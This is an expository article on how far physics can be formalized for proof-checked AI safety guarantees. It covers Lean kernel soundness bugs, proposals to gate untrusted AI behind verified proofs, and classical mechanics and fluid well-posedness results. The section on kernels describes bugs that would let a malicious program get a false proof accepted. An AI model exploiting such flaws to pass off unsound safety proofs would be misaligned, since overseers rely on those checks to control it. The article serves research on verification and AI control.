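# How Much of Physics Can Be Formalized for Machine-Checked AI Safety Proofs

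## What a machine-checked proof about the physical world requires

Formalized physics means writing physical laws, and arguments based on them, in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Mathematicians pursue it for its own sake, and engineers use parts of it to verify the controllers of trains, aircraft and medical devices. Some AI safety researchers now want to use it too. They propose that an AI system should act only when a computer has checked a proof that the action is safe. Such a proof is always about a mathematical description of the world, so its value depends on how much of physics can be described exactly enough to reason from, and on how accurate that description is.

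### Proof assistants and their kernels

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean or Isabelle, in which people write definitions and proofs so that a computer can check every step. These proofs must include the steps that a printed proof leaves for an expert to fill in. Writing everything out by hand would be very tedious, so users type short commands, called tactics, each of which runs a program that builds part of the full proof. The finished proof then goes to the kernel, the small part of the software that checks it. Lean's reference manual describes the kernel as a minimal program that "does nothing other than check proof terms", where a proof term is the complete proof written in the system's basic logical language.

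The kernel is small because users have to trust it. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people writing their own checker, explains this design using the de Bruijn criterion. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it outputs its proofs in a small core language, however complicated the programs that searched for them. A bug in those programs can waste time, but it cannot get a false theorem past a correct kernel. An AI model that writes proofs is another such search program, so users don't need to know whether it is honest.

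Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two that would have let a malicious program get a proof of a contradiction accepted, and from a contradiction every other statement follows. Patrick Hulin discovered one of them with the help of an AI model, according to Lean's release note of 22 July 2026. It mattered little, because a program able to exploit it already had more direct ways to cheat. Ramana Kumar discovered the other, which was more serious because it worked even against the tool that the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, according to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026. The cause was a missing check in the kernel's code, and *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* finds no flaw in the underlying logic.

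The usual defence is to run several kernels written by different people. A Lean (2026) presentation lists versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and reasons that disagreements between them expose bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2026) describes the Lean version, which runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original and can recheck all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The Rust checker did not have Kumar's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second kernel therefore lowers the risk without removing it. For proofs about physical objects, the larger risk is in the statements that people give the kernel.

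### Proposals to let an AI act only on proof

Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases a plan for controlling very capable AI on this asymmetry. The checker for the proof system Metamath is 300 lines of Python. People who understand those lines and the statement to be proved can leave finding the proof to a powerful AI they do not trust, because no degree of intelligence lets a system prove a falsehood. The plan starts from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a formal proof that running it will meet certain specifications, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

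Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea from programs to machines. They define a "provable contract" as a set of rules that secure hardware enforces by checking for compliance before a device acts. A DNA synthesizer would not run without a proof that its product is safe, and a drone would not take off without a proof about its flight. Further contracts would govern who may change these rules. The statement to be proved about a password system concerns only code, and Tegmark and Omohundro regard it as easy to write, but a statement about a synthesizer or a drone concerns physical matter. They list this difficulty among their open problems. One can approximate any physical system as a computation, but someone then has to bound the error of the approximation and turn it into a bound on behaviour. They suggest that formalizing "the hierarchy of approximations used by physicists" would be a useful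 step.

A year later, Tegmark, Omohundro and fifteen others set out a more general design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In the simplest case this evidence is a formal proof. It may also be a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that converges with more computing time.

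The world model must cover every effect that bears on the specification, but it need not be complete. Where it is uncertain, it should if possible allow too many behaviours rather than too few. For example, it can represent a person in the room as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must then show to be harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give, from no model at all, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to causal models that human experts have fully audited. Above these they place models that someone has formally verified as "sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws". The state of physics matters most for models of this kind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes such abstractions among its research goals and adds that they "remain challenging to construct".

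The British research agency ARIA funds a programme of this kind. It began in 2024 with the aim of building agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers. By May 2026 it had turned to general verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann observes that as the search for proofs scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. A very small proof can show what those assumptions look like.

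### A proof about a braking cart

A cart moves at 10 metres per second towards a wall 12 metres away and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Write p for the distance it has covered, v for its speed and b for the braking rate. While the cart moves, p grows at the rate v, and v falls at the rate b:

p′ = v,  v′ = −b,  with p = 0 and v = 10 at the start, and b = 5.

The quantity p + v²/2b is the distance covered plus the distance still needed to stop. Its rate of change is v + (2v · (−b))/2b = v − v = 0, so it stays at its starting value of 0 + 100/10 = 10. Since v²/2b is never negative, p can never exceed 10, and the cart stops 2 metres short of the wall.

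A proof about motion can avoid solving the equations by finding a quantity that the motion leaves unchanged, which a computer can check with a little algebra. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of this argument for a car that must halt at a stop sign. KeYmaera is a prover for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. The theorem has the form "if the starting conditions hold, then every motion that the model allows meets the requirement". The condition for a safe position is p + v²/(2B) < S, where p is the car's position, v its speed, B the braking rate and S the position of the sign.

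The proof establishes only that conditional statement, which rests on many assumptions. The cart starts exactly 12 metres from a stationary wall, moving towards it at exactly 10 metres per second. The brakes act at once and slow the cart at a constant rate of exactly 5 metres per second squared. The cart has no length. It also never rolls backwards, which the two equations do not guarantee. Under those equations alone, the cart stops after two seconds and then reverses, passing its starting point after four seconds at 10 metres per second. Quesel and colleagues meet the same problem and add the condition v ≥ 0 to their model by hand, because braking does not drive a real car backwards.

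Small errors in these assumptions can keep the cart from stopping in time. If the brakes slow it at only 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 12.5 metres. If its true speed is 11 metres per second, the distance is 12.1 metres. A delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes engage adds 3 metres. A more general theorem can cover some of these errors. If it allows any speed up to 10.2 metres per second and any braking rate of at least 4.8 metres per second squared, the worst-case stopping distance is 10.2²/9.6, or about 10.84 metres, and the cart still stops in time. But someone has to confirm that the real cart's speed and braking rate fall within those ranges.

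### Five demands on the physics

Five separate conditions hold for the cart. The law of motion has a precise statement, and its solutions exist and are unique. The engineering model either follows from a deeper law or is explicitly assumed. A computer can calculate the answer with a proved limit on the error. The real cart behaves as the model predicts. A physical theory can do well on any one of these conditions and badly on another.

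A sentence can be true without being precise enough for a machine-checked proof. For example, "The brakes slow the cart at 5 metres per second squared" leaves open what happens at speed zero. A reader fills this in without noticing, but a proof assistant cannot, so someone has to write down either that the model stops at v = 0 or that the braking force vanishes there. These two choices give different mathematical objects.

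Mathematicians call equations well-posed when a solution exists, is unique and changes continuously with the starting data. A safety proof needs existence because a theorem about "every motion that obeys the law" is trivially true, and therefore worthless, if no motion obeys it. Uniqueness can fail even in simple equations. If x starts at 0 and grows at the rate 2√x, it may stay at 0 forever or follow x = t². A proof that covers all solutions still holds in this case, but a simulation that computes only one may miss a dangerous one. Continuity matters because sensors measure the starting state only approximately.

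Solutions can also exist for only a limited time. If x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x², the solution is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. This is a blow-up, in which a smooth solution breaks down because some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. A safety theorem about the smooth solution does not apply after that time. Mathematicians often continue past such points with weak solutions, which satisfy the equations only on average and need not be smooth or unique. For example, if the cart's braking force vanishes at rest, the graph of its speed has a corner at two seconds, where v′ has no value. The motion still obeys the law in an averaged sense, since the change in speed over any stretch of time equals the accumulated braking. This determines a single motion for the cart, but for harder equations, a proof that some weak solution exists may not establish which one the real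 system follows.

The braking rate of 5 metres per second squared belongs to an effective model, one that describes large-scale behaviour without tracking the underlying particles or fields. An engineer measures this rate rather than deriving it from the atoms of the brake pads. Dalrymple and colleagues give an exact condition for a derived model to be a sound abstraction. If the detailed law is applied to any detailed state and the outcome is translated into the coarse description, the result must be one that the coarse law allows when applied to the translation of the original state. For the cart, the detailed state would be the position and velocity of every atom, and the coarse state would be just p and v. A coarse model with a braking rate of exactly 5 would almost certainly fail this test because real friction fluctuates, but a model that allows any rate between 4.8 and 5.2 might pass.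 An engineer who cannot show that it passes may still assume the range, and the proof will still go through, but that part of it will rest on measurement instead of the deeper law.

The cart's stopping distance is a fraction, so the computer can work it out exactly. But if air resistance slows the cart by a further 0.01v², the stopping distance becomes 50 times the natural logarithm of 1.2, a number with no finite decimal expansion. A pocket calculator gives 9.116 metres but doesn't prove that any digit is correct. A certified calculation would prove that the logarithm lies between 0.1823 and 0.1824, so that the distance lies between 9.115 and 9.12 metres. A region proven to contain the exact answer is called an enclosure. Running time can also be a problem. KeYmaera reduces its problems to statements about real numbers that a known procedure can always settle, but Quesel and colleagues note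 that the worst-case running time of any such procedure is doubly exponential.

Whether a real object behaves as its model predicts is an empirical question that no proof can settle. The difference between predicted and actual behaviour is the model error, which people learn about from experiments. The standard equation for the spread of heat is well-posed, but it wrongly predicts that a flame at one end of a rod warms the far end instantly, however long the rod. Equations can also be useful before they are fully understood mathematically. Engineers spent the twentieth century designing aircraft with fluid equations whose solutions nobody had then proved to stay smooth. Fulton (2017), in *KeYmaera X*, a tutorial on KeYmaera's successor, tells users that the software gives strong evidence of safety but that "you need to provide the model".

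Doubt about the model also limits confidence in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example in which the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A flawless proof about n steps then justifies confidence of only (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system will stay safe, which is about 37 percent when ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000. They recommend that the specification require the system to stay in conditions where the model's physics is known to be accurate, and that monitors compare the model with incoming observations while the system runs. If the two diverge, a trustworthy backup should take over, because simply switching off the controller of a moving vehicle, for example, would be unsafe.

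## Existence theorems for classical mechanics and electromagnetism

The braking cart's motion has an explicit formula, so no general theorem is needed to show that it exists. The equations of motion for a robot arm rarely have a closed-form solution, so a proof about every motion of the arm must rely on a general theorem that solutions exist. Classical mechanics has such a theorem, which covers most smooth models but fails for some models of point particles and rigid contact. Charges that respond to their own fields cause a different problem.

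### The Picard-Lindelöf theorem

Write the state of a system as a list of numbers x, such as the positions and velocities of its parts, and write the law of motion as x′ = f(t, x). Newton's second law takes this form because force divided by mass gives the rate of change of velocity. The Picard-Lindelöf theorem puts two conditions on f. It must be continuous, and near the starting state it must be Lipschitz in x, which means that some constant L satisfies

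|f(t, x) − f(t, y)| ≤ L |x − y|

for all nearby states x and y. Exactly one solution then passes through the starting state, for at least a short time.

The proof constructs this solution by repeatedly improving a guess, starting with the guess that the system never moves. Applying f to a guess gives the velocity the system would have if the guess were right, and integrating that velocity over time gives the next guess. Over a short enough time, the Lipschitz condition makes each correction smaller than the last, so the guesses converge. The same condition limits how fast solutions can separate. Two solutions that start a distance d apart are at most d·e^(Lt) apart after time t. This bound may be large, but it shrinks to zero as d does. The model is therefore well-posed for as long as the solution lasts.

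Any f with continuous derivatives is Lipschitz near every point, so the Picard–Lindelöf theorem applies to x′ = f(x) for the usual models of springs, pendulums and air resistance. Dupont notes in *Existence and Uniqueness of Rigid-Body Dynamics with Coulomb Friction* that engineers can often use this theorem for robots. The theorem guarantees a solution only for a short time because some solutions, such as those of x′ = x² that start above zero, become infinite in finite time. A pendulum's solutions exist for all time because the gravitational force on it is bounded.

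### Norton's dome

The equation x′ = 2√x has many solutions from x = 0, and the philosopher John Norton devised a mechanical system with the same defect. A point particle rests on top of a frictionless dome. At a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by (2c/3g)r^(3/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is a constant. The slope is then (c/g)√r, and Newton's second law becomes

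r″ = c√r, with r = 0 and r′ = 0 at the start.

The particle can stay at the top forever. It can also stay there until any time T, which the equation does not determine, and then slide off along r = c²(t − T)⁴/144. Differentiating this twice gives c²(t − T)²/12, which equals c√r. At time T the position, velocity and acceleration of the sliding solution are all zero, matching the resting solution, so Newton's law holds at every instant.

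On Norton's dome, the Lipschitz condition fails only at the top, as Dantas (2018) observes in *A Note on Norton's Dome*. Between the top and a point at distance r, the acceleration changes by c√r. That change divided by the distance is c/√r, which grows without limit as r approaches zero. *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems* (2020) describes a family of hills, due to David Malament, that have the same problem.

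Replacing the particle on Norton's dome with a ball of any size rules out spontaneous motion. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, used a rigid sphere of radius ρ. The dome's curvature is infinite at the top, but the centre of the sphere travels on a rounder path above it. If q is the distance that the centre has moved, then near the top q″ ≈ (g/ρ)q. The acceleration never changes faster than g/ρ per unit of distance, so the Lipschitz condition holds, and for a sphere starting at rest at the top, staying at rest is the only solution. The equilibrium is still unstable, so the slightest push will send the sphere down, but it will not move without one. The spontaneous motion therefore comes from idealizing the body as a point.

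### Point masses under gravity

Newton's gravitational force between two point masses is proportional to 1/r², so it is undefined at r = 0. *Struggles with the Continuum* (Baez, 2016) surveys problems, starting with gravity, that arise in physical theories because they treat space as continuous, which lets distances shrink without limit.

While the masses stay apart, the force is smooth and the Picard-Lindelöf theorem applies. Painlevé proved in 1897 that a solution breaks down exactly when the smallest distance between any two bodies goes to zero, a result that *Understanding the Dynamics of Collision and Near-Collision Motions in the N-Body Problem* (2012) states in modern form. The simplest such breakdown is a collision. Two one-kilogram point masses released at rest one metre apart in empty space collide after about 27 hours, at infinite speed. Mathematicians can continue the motion past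 a two-body collision in a natural way that preserves energy and momentum, but Baez notes that simultaneous collisions of three or more bodies are harder.

A solution can also break down without a collision. Xia proved in 1992 that five bodies can fly off to infinity in a finite time. In Baez's account, two pairs of heavy bodies orbit each other closely, and a lighter body travels back and forth between the pairs. With each pass, the pairs move apart faster and the bodies within each pair move closer together. This is possible because point masses can release unlimited energy as they approach each other, and Newtonian physics has no speed limit. The lighter body makes infinitely many trips in a finite time. At the end of that time the pairs reach infinity, and the solution is undefined afterward. Painlevé had shown that three bodies cannot do this. *Noncollision Singularities in a Planar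 Four-body Problem* (2014) gives an example with four, but leaves open whether it can happen when all four masses are comparable.

These events may have probability zero. Saari proved in the 1970s that the set of starting states leading to collisions has zero volume for any number of bodies, and that the same is true of every kind of breakdown for up to four bodies. *A general improbability result for non-collision singularities* (2026) extends this to larger systems when the breakdown happens within subsystems of at most four bodies. Baez describes the general case of five or more as open, and *Blow-Up, Asymptotics, and Improbability of Collision Singularities in the n-Body Problem* (September 2026) still called the possible motions unknown.

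A proof about satellites can avoid this question by assuming, or better, proving that every pair of bodies stays at least some fixed distance apart. The forces are then bounded, so the solution continues. Real planets have radii, so they touch long before the distance between their centers reaches zero. Modeling bodies with radii therefore removes both kinds of breakdown, but the model then needs a law for what happens when they touch.

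### The Painlevé paradox

Coulomb's law is the usual model of friction between touching bodies. If one surface presses on another with force N and slides, friction opposes the sliding with force μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If the surfaces do not slide, friction can take any value up to μN. The force therefore jumps when the direction of sliding reverses, so f is not continuous and the Picard-Lindelöf theorem does not apply.

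The difficulty arises even for a brick on a ramp. Stewart (2000), in *Rigid-Body Dynamics with Friction and Impact*, writes its equation with a friction term that is positive for sliding in one direction, negative for the other and zero at rest. A brick that has stopped would then be subject to gravity but no friction, so it could not stay at rest as real bricks do. The standard fix, from Filippov around 1960, lets the friction at rest take any value between the two sliding values, so the equation has a solution in which the brick stays still.

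That repair is not enough when a rigid body can also rotate. In 1895 Paul Painlevé published examples, anticipated by Jellett, in which rigid bodies with friction have no possible motion or more than one. The best known is a rod that slides across a table with its lower end in front, like a piece of chalk that someone pushes along a blackboard. Let the rod be uniform, with mass m and half-length l, at an angle θ to the table, and let it rotate at a rate ω. The upward acceleration of the lower end is

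lω² sin θ − g + (N/m)·p, with p = 1 + 3cos²θ − 3μ sin θ cos θ.

This equation is from Hogan and Kristiansen's *On the regularization of impact without collision* (2017), written here in ordinary units. The number p describes how the end responds when the table pushes on it. The 1 is there because the push lifts the whole rod, and the 3cos²θ is there because the push also rotates the end upwards. The last term is negative because friction pulls backwards on the leading end, which tips the rod towards the vertical and drives the end into the table.

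Rigid contact adds three requirements. The end cannot accelerate into the table, the table cannot pull on the rod, and the table stops pushing once the end lifts off. At an angle of about 63 degrees, where tan θ = 2, and with μ = 1.5, p = 1 + 0.6 − 1.8 = −0.2. If the rod is not rotating, the end accelerates at −9.8 − 0.2N/m metres per second squared. With no push from the table, the end accelerates downwards through the surface, and any push increases that downward acceleration. Holding the end level would require a negative force, meaning the table would have to pull, so no acceleration satisfies all three requirements.

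The same rod can also have more than one motion that obeys every law in the model. If it is 20 centimetres long and rotates at 11.5 radians per second, the upward acceleration of its sliding end is about 2 − 0.2N/m, in metres per second squared, where N is the normal force and m is the rod's mass. The end can lift off, with N = 0 and an acceleration of 2, or keep sliding, with N/m = 10 and no vertical acceleration.

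A friction coefficient of 1.5 is high, since most materials have values well below 1. The paradox requires μ above 4/3 for a uniform rod, but Champneys and Várkonyi (2016), in *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics*, argue that this is no reason to dismiss it, because the threshold depends on how the mass is distributed. For a rod with one fifth of the uniform rod's moment of inertia, Hogan and Kristiansen's formula gives a threshold of about 0.53, and the threshold falls to zero as the mass concentrates at the centre.

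It also matters whether a rod can slide into such a state or has to start there. For motion in a plane, Champneys and Várkonyi report that a sliding rod can approach the paradox only through a critical state in which p and the free acceleration lω² sin θ − g are both zero. A uniform rod can do this only if μ is above about 1.54, so the rod in the example would have to start in its paradoxical state. They calculate that in three dimensions a rod can slide directly into the paradoxical region, and they call what happens next an open question.

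### Impulses and compliant contact

The dispute over Painlevé's examples peaked between 1905 and 1910, according to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026). It led to two repairs, one that allows velocities to jump even without a collision and one that drops the assumption of perfect rigidity.

The argument that the rod has no possible motion assumes that all forces are finite. Stewart drops this assumption and lets the table exert an enormous force for an instant, which stops the lower end from sliding. Friction then no longer has to equal μN. In the example, the response to a push from the table changes from −0.2 to about +1.2, so the table can now drive the end upwards. This sudden change of velocity is an impact without collision.

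Stewart turned this idea into an existence theorem. As Stewart explains in *Simulation of Rigid-Body Dynamics with Impact and Friction*, the standard existence theorems do not apply to impact with friction, so the proof uses a numerical method. The method divides time into short steps and computes only the total impulse during each step, which is finite even when the force is not. The contact rules then become an algebraic problem that always has a solution. A bound on the energy keeps the velocities from growing too fast. As the steps shrink, some sequence of the computed motions converges, and the hardest part is to show that the limit still obeys Coulomb's friction law.

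The theorem covers Painlevé's rod, but it assumes a single contact, impacts without bounce, and friction along one line. It allows friction in two directions only under a further condition, which rules out paradoxes of Painlevé's kind. It also does not guarantee a unique solution. For the rotating rod, Stewart counts three solutions: lifting off, continued sliding, and an impact without collision.

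In a compliant contact model, the surfaces give slightly, like a stiff spring with some damping. Hogan and Kristiansen proved that, where the rigid model has no solution, the rod in the compliant model undergoes a very rapid impact without collision. Where the rigid model has several solutions, they proved that an impact follows if the rod's end starts with a downward speed above a certain threshold, and that otherwise the rod lifts off. This threshold shrinks towards zero as the contact becomes stiffer. The compliant model therefore picks out one motion, but for a hard surface the choice depends on a speed too small to measure, so a safety proof would have to cover both outcomes.

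Champneys and Várkonyi conclude that the paradox is a failure of rigid-body mechanics and "not about the real world". But the paradox does mark conditions under which real machines, including some robots, are extremely sensitive. One two-link arm hops when it pushes a fingertip across a surface, and the friction needed for this falls to zero as the arm gets closer to the surface. Hogan and Kristiansen cite experimental evidence of impact without collision. Simple walking machines can have a related instability when a foot slips.

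A verifier for robots must model contact, because gripping, walking and assembly all depend on it. Many simulators avoid the cases where no solution exists by computing impulses over fixed time steps, as Stewart does. *CENIC* (2025) notes that these methods sacrifice guaranteed accuracy for a predictable running time. That may be acceptable for training a robot, but a proof needs the guarantee.

### Charges and their own fields

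Maxwell's equations describe how charges and currents produce electric and magnetic fields. The equations are well-posed if the charges and currents are specified in advance and conserve charge. Baez states that solutions exist when the starting fields are consistent with the charges. Solutions with finite energy are also unique. If two solutions have the same charges, currents and starting fields, their difference solves the equations with no charges or currents and starts at zero, because the equations are linear. The energy of a field without charges or currents stays constant, so the difference remains zero. An engineer who knows the current in an antenna can therefore rely on the equations to determine its field.

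Problems arise when the charges move in response to the fields, because each charge also produces a field of its own. The field of a point charge e at distance r is e/(4πε₀r²), where ε₀ is a constant of nature. This field is undefined at the charge itself, where the force law must be evaluated. Its energy outside a sphere of radius R is e²/(8πε₀R), which grows without bound as R shrinks to zero.

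Physicists tried to get around this by computing the force that a small charged sphere exerts on itself and then shrinking the sphere. To keep the total mass at its measured value, they had to give the particle a mass of its own that goes to minus infinity. What remains, at low speeds, is the Abraham-Lorentz equation

ma = F + mτa′,

where a is the acceleration, F the external force and τ a time of about 10⁻²³ seconds for an electron. The last term represents the recoil from the radiation that an accelerating charge gives off. With no external force the equation reduces to a = τa′, which has the solution a = a₀e^(t/τ), as *Elimination of Pathological Solutions of the Abraham-Lorentz Equation of Motion* (2022) shows. Unless its acceleration is exactly zero at the start, an electron in empty space speeds up by itself. After 10⁻²¹ seconds the acceleration has grown by a factor of about 10⁴³.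 Physicists call this a runaway solution, and nobody has ever observed one.

The Picard-Lindelöf theorem applies to this equation once the state includes the starting acceleration, and exactly one solution exists, defined for all time. A proof assistant would accept a theorem about runaway electrons just as it would accept one about the cart. In the relativistic version, the charge approaches the speed of light instead of exceeding it, and *On the initial value formulation of classical electrodynamics* (2016) finds that this happens for almost all starting accelerations.

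Dirac proposed allowing only solutions whose final acceleration is well behaved. This removes the runaways, but the acceleration then depends on an average of the force over roughly the next 10⁻²³ seconds, so the charge begins to move before the force arrives. Kijowski and colleagues instead restricted how the field may behave near each charge. In 1998 they proved that, for any number of charges, a unique solution exists for a short time. Baez points out that runaways remain possible in their theory and that apparently nobody has proved that its solutions last.

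Runaway solutions arise from treating the charge as a point. *Reduced-order Abraham-Lorentz-Dirac equation and the consistency of classical electromagnetism* (2014) argues that no runaways are known in correct calculations with a charge of finite size. On this view, the Abraham-Lorentz equation is an approximation that people mistook for an exact law.

Another repair is to apply the theory only above a smallest length or below a largest energy, called a cutoff. *Comments on initial conditions for the Abraham-Lorentz(-Dirac) equation* (2014) finds that this helps to resolve many of the problems. If the force changes slowly compared with τ, the recoil is a small correction, and one can replace a′ in the recoil term with the rate of change of F/m. The equation then needs only a starting position and velocity, and a free charge moves at constant speed. The cutoff excludes little that the classical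 theory could describe accurately, because quantum effects become important at distances hundreds of times larger than the 10⁻¹⁵ metres or so at which an electron's field energy would account for its whole mass.

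## Existence and breakdown theorems for fluids

The state of a robot arm is a short list of numbers, but a fluid has a velocity at every point of the space it fills. Its law of motion involves derivatives in space as well as time, so the Picard-Lindelöf theorem no longer applies directly. For general three-dimensional flows, other theorems about the standard fluid equations guarantee either a smooth solution for a short time or a weak solution for all time. Until September 2026 nobody knew whether any smooth viscous flow could break down, but several theorems now show that some can.

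### The Navier-Stokes equations

Let u(x, t) be the velocity of the fluid at the point x and time t. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the Navier-Stokes equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0.

The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, and its left side is the parcel's acceleration. The term ∂u/∂t is the rate at which velocity changes at a fixed point. The term (u·∇)u is the rate at which the parcel's velocity changes because it moves to where the velocity is different. Water in a narrowing pipe speeds up in this way even if the flow at each fixed point is steady. Most of the mathematical difficulty comes from (u·∇)u, which multiplies the velocity by its own derivatives.

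On the right side, −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure to low, where p is pressure divided by density. The term νΔu represents viscosity, the friction between neighbouring layers, which pulls each parcel towards the average velocity of its surroundings. For water, ν is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second. The term f is any outside force per unit of mass, such as stirring. The second equation means that as much fluid leaves each small region as enters it. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

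In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to settle whether viscosity always keeps a three-dimensional flow smooth. A proof of any one of four statements would win the prize. In statements A and B, every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever if no outside force acts on it. The setting is all of space for A and a box whose opposite faces are joined for B. In statements C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown in those same two settings, respectively. In all of space, the flow's energy must also stay bounded, which excludes flows that draw on an infinite supply of it.

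### Leray's weak solutions

Jean Leray proved in 1934 that weak solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations exist for all time from any starting flow with finite energy. A weak solution satisfies the equations on average, meaning that the two sides have equal integrals over space and time after both are multiplied by any smooth test field. Integration by parts moves derivatives from the velocity u to the test field, so u can be quite rough.

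Leray first blurred the velocity that carries the fluid along, which makes the equations easier to solve, and then reduced the blurring to zero. Conservation of energy keeps the approximate flows under control. Without an outside force it gives

½‖u(t)‖² + ν∫‖∇u‖² ≤ ½‖u(0)‖²,

where the integral runs from time 0 to t. Here ‖u‖ is the L² norm, meaning that ‖u‖² is the integral of |u|² over all of space. As in Stewart's theorem on friction, some sequence of approximations converges, but the proof does not exclude a second sequence that converges to something else.

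In two dimensions much more is true. The reason is visible in the equation for the vorticity ω, which measures how fast the fluid spins at each point. Without an outside force it is

∂ω/∂t + (u·∇)ω = (ω·∇)u + νΔω.

The term (ω·∇)u describes vortex stretching. A column of spinning fluid spins faster as it gets longer and thinner, like a skater pulling in both arms. In a two-dimensional flow, the vorticity points out of the plane and the velocity does not vary in that direction, so the term vanishes. The maximum vorticity therefore cannot increase, and smooth flows stay smooth forever, with or without viscosity.

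### How long smooth flow is guaranteed

In three dimensions, a smooth starting flow with finite energy has a unique smooth solution for at least a short time. One can calculate how short by following ‖∇u‖², the integral of the squared velocity gradients. Viscosity lowers it at the rate 2ν‖Δu‖². The term (u·∇)u raises it at a rate of at most 2·max|u|·‖∇u‖·‖Δu‖. In unbounded space, the top speed satisfies max|u|² ≤ ‖∇u‖·‖Δu‖/2π. Combining these and allowing for the worst possible value of ‖Δu‖ gives

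d/dt ‖∇u‖² ≤ K‖∇u‖⁶/ν³, with K = 27/(512π²) ≈ 0.0053.

This inequality allows ‖∇u‖² to grow like a solution of y′ = (K/ν³)y³, which becomes infinite in finite time just as solutions of x′ = x² do. The flow is certain to stay smooth only until then, which means for a time

T ≥ c·ν³/‖∇u‖⁴, with c = 1/(2K) ≈ 94,

where ‖∇u‖ takes its starting value.

Suppose someone stirs 100 millilitres of water so that the velocity gradients are about 10 per second. The volume is 10⁻⁴ cubic metres, so ‖∇u‖² is about 10² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻², and ‖∇u‖⁴ is about 10⁻⁴. Since ν³ is 10⁻¹⁸, the ratio ν³/‖∇u‖⁴ is about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Multiplying by the constant extends the guarantee to about 10⁻¹² seconds. The walls of a cup would change the constant, but not enough to make the guarantee useful.

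The same inequalities give a stronger result for slow or small flows. If ‖u‖·‖∇u‖ ≤ 2πν² at the start, viscosity outweighs the other term from then on, the gradients only shrink, and the flow stays smooth forever. The stirred water, at 10 centimetres per second, fails this condition because the left side is about 10⁻⁴ and the right side is about 6 × 10⁻¹². A nanolitre of water with internal speeds of a millimetre per second meets it, with a left side of about 10⁻¹⁴. A proof about very small volumes of liquid may therefore be able to use this theorem, once someone has adapted it to the walls and pumps of the device.

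Energy bounds alone cannot prove that larger flows stay smooth. If one shrinks a flow by a factor of λ, multiplies its speeds by λ and runs it λ² times as fast, it still satisfies the Navier-Stokes equations but has only 1/λ of the energy. A limit on energy therefore does little to restrain fast motion in a tiny region. In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Tao (2014) made this obstacle precise by altering the nonlinear term in a way that preserved the energy law and essentially all the standard estimates, then constructing solutions of the altered equation that blow up. Any proof that solutions of the original equations stay smooth would have to use some finer property of those equations.

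### Blow-up under a smooth force

Any incompressible flow satisfies the Navier-Stokes equations for some force f, which can be computed as the amount by which the flow fails to satisfy the equations with f = 0. If the flow blows up, this force usually does too. The difficulty is finding a flow whose speeds or gradients become infinite while the force stays smooth, with all its derivatives finite, up to and including the moment of breakdown.

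Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to do this for the Euler equations, but their force was not fully smooth. On 7 September 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released a proof with a smooth force. They used AI heavily and also formalized the proof in Lean. According to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), their theorem is about a fluid without viscosity that fills all of space, and it assumes a smooth starting velocity that vanishes outside a bounded region.

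The method builds the flow in layers, as Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. It starts with a smooth flow and adds a ripple with a much shorter wavelength. The ripple almost satisfies the equations on top of the existing flow, so it needs only a tiny extra force. The method repeats this step endlessly with ever finer ripples. Each layer makes the flow more violent near the chosen moment, but the extra forces shrink so fast that their sum is smooth. In a Mastodon post, Tao (2026) adds that the coarser layers amplify each new one exponentially, while the new one hardly affects them.

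OpenAI announced the corresponding theorem for Navier-Stokes on 8 September. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group with about 10,000 AI agents working at once completed the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that a public dispute over credit raised the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

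OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that, for every positive viscosity, a smooth force can make the top speed of a fluid that fills all of space and starts at rest become infinite at time 1. The force acts only in a bounded region and for a bounded time, and the fluid's energy stays bounded. This proves statement C, and a version in the periodic box proves statement D.

The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and shoots out along its axis. At time τ before the breakdown, the radius of its core is proportional to τ^(1/2) and its height to τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h). The core's volume is therefore proportional to τ^(3/2−h), and its kinetic energy, which scales as the volume times the square of the speed, is proportional to τ^(1/2−3h). This energy goes to zero as the breakdown approaches, so the speed can become infinite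 even though the flow has finite energy.

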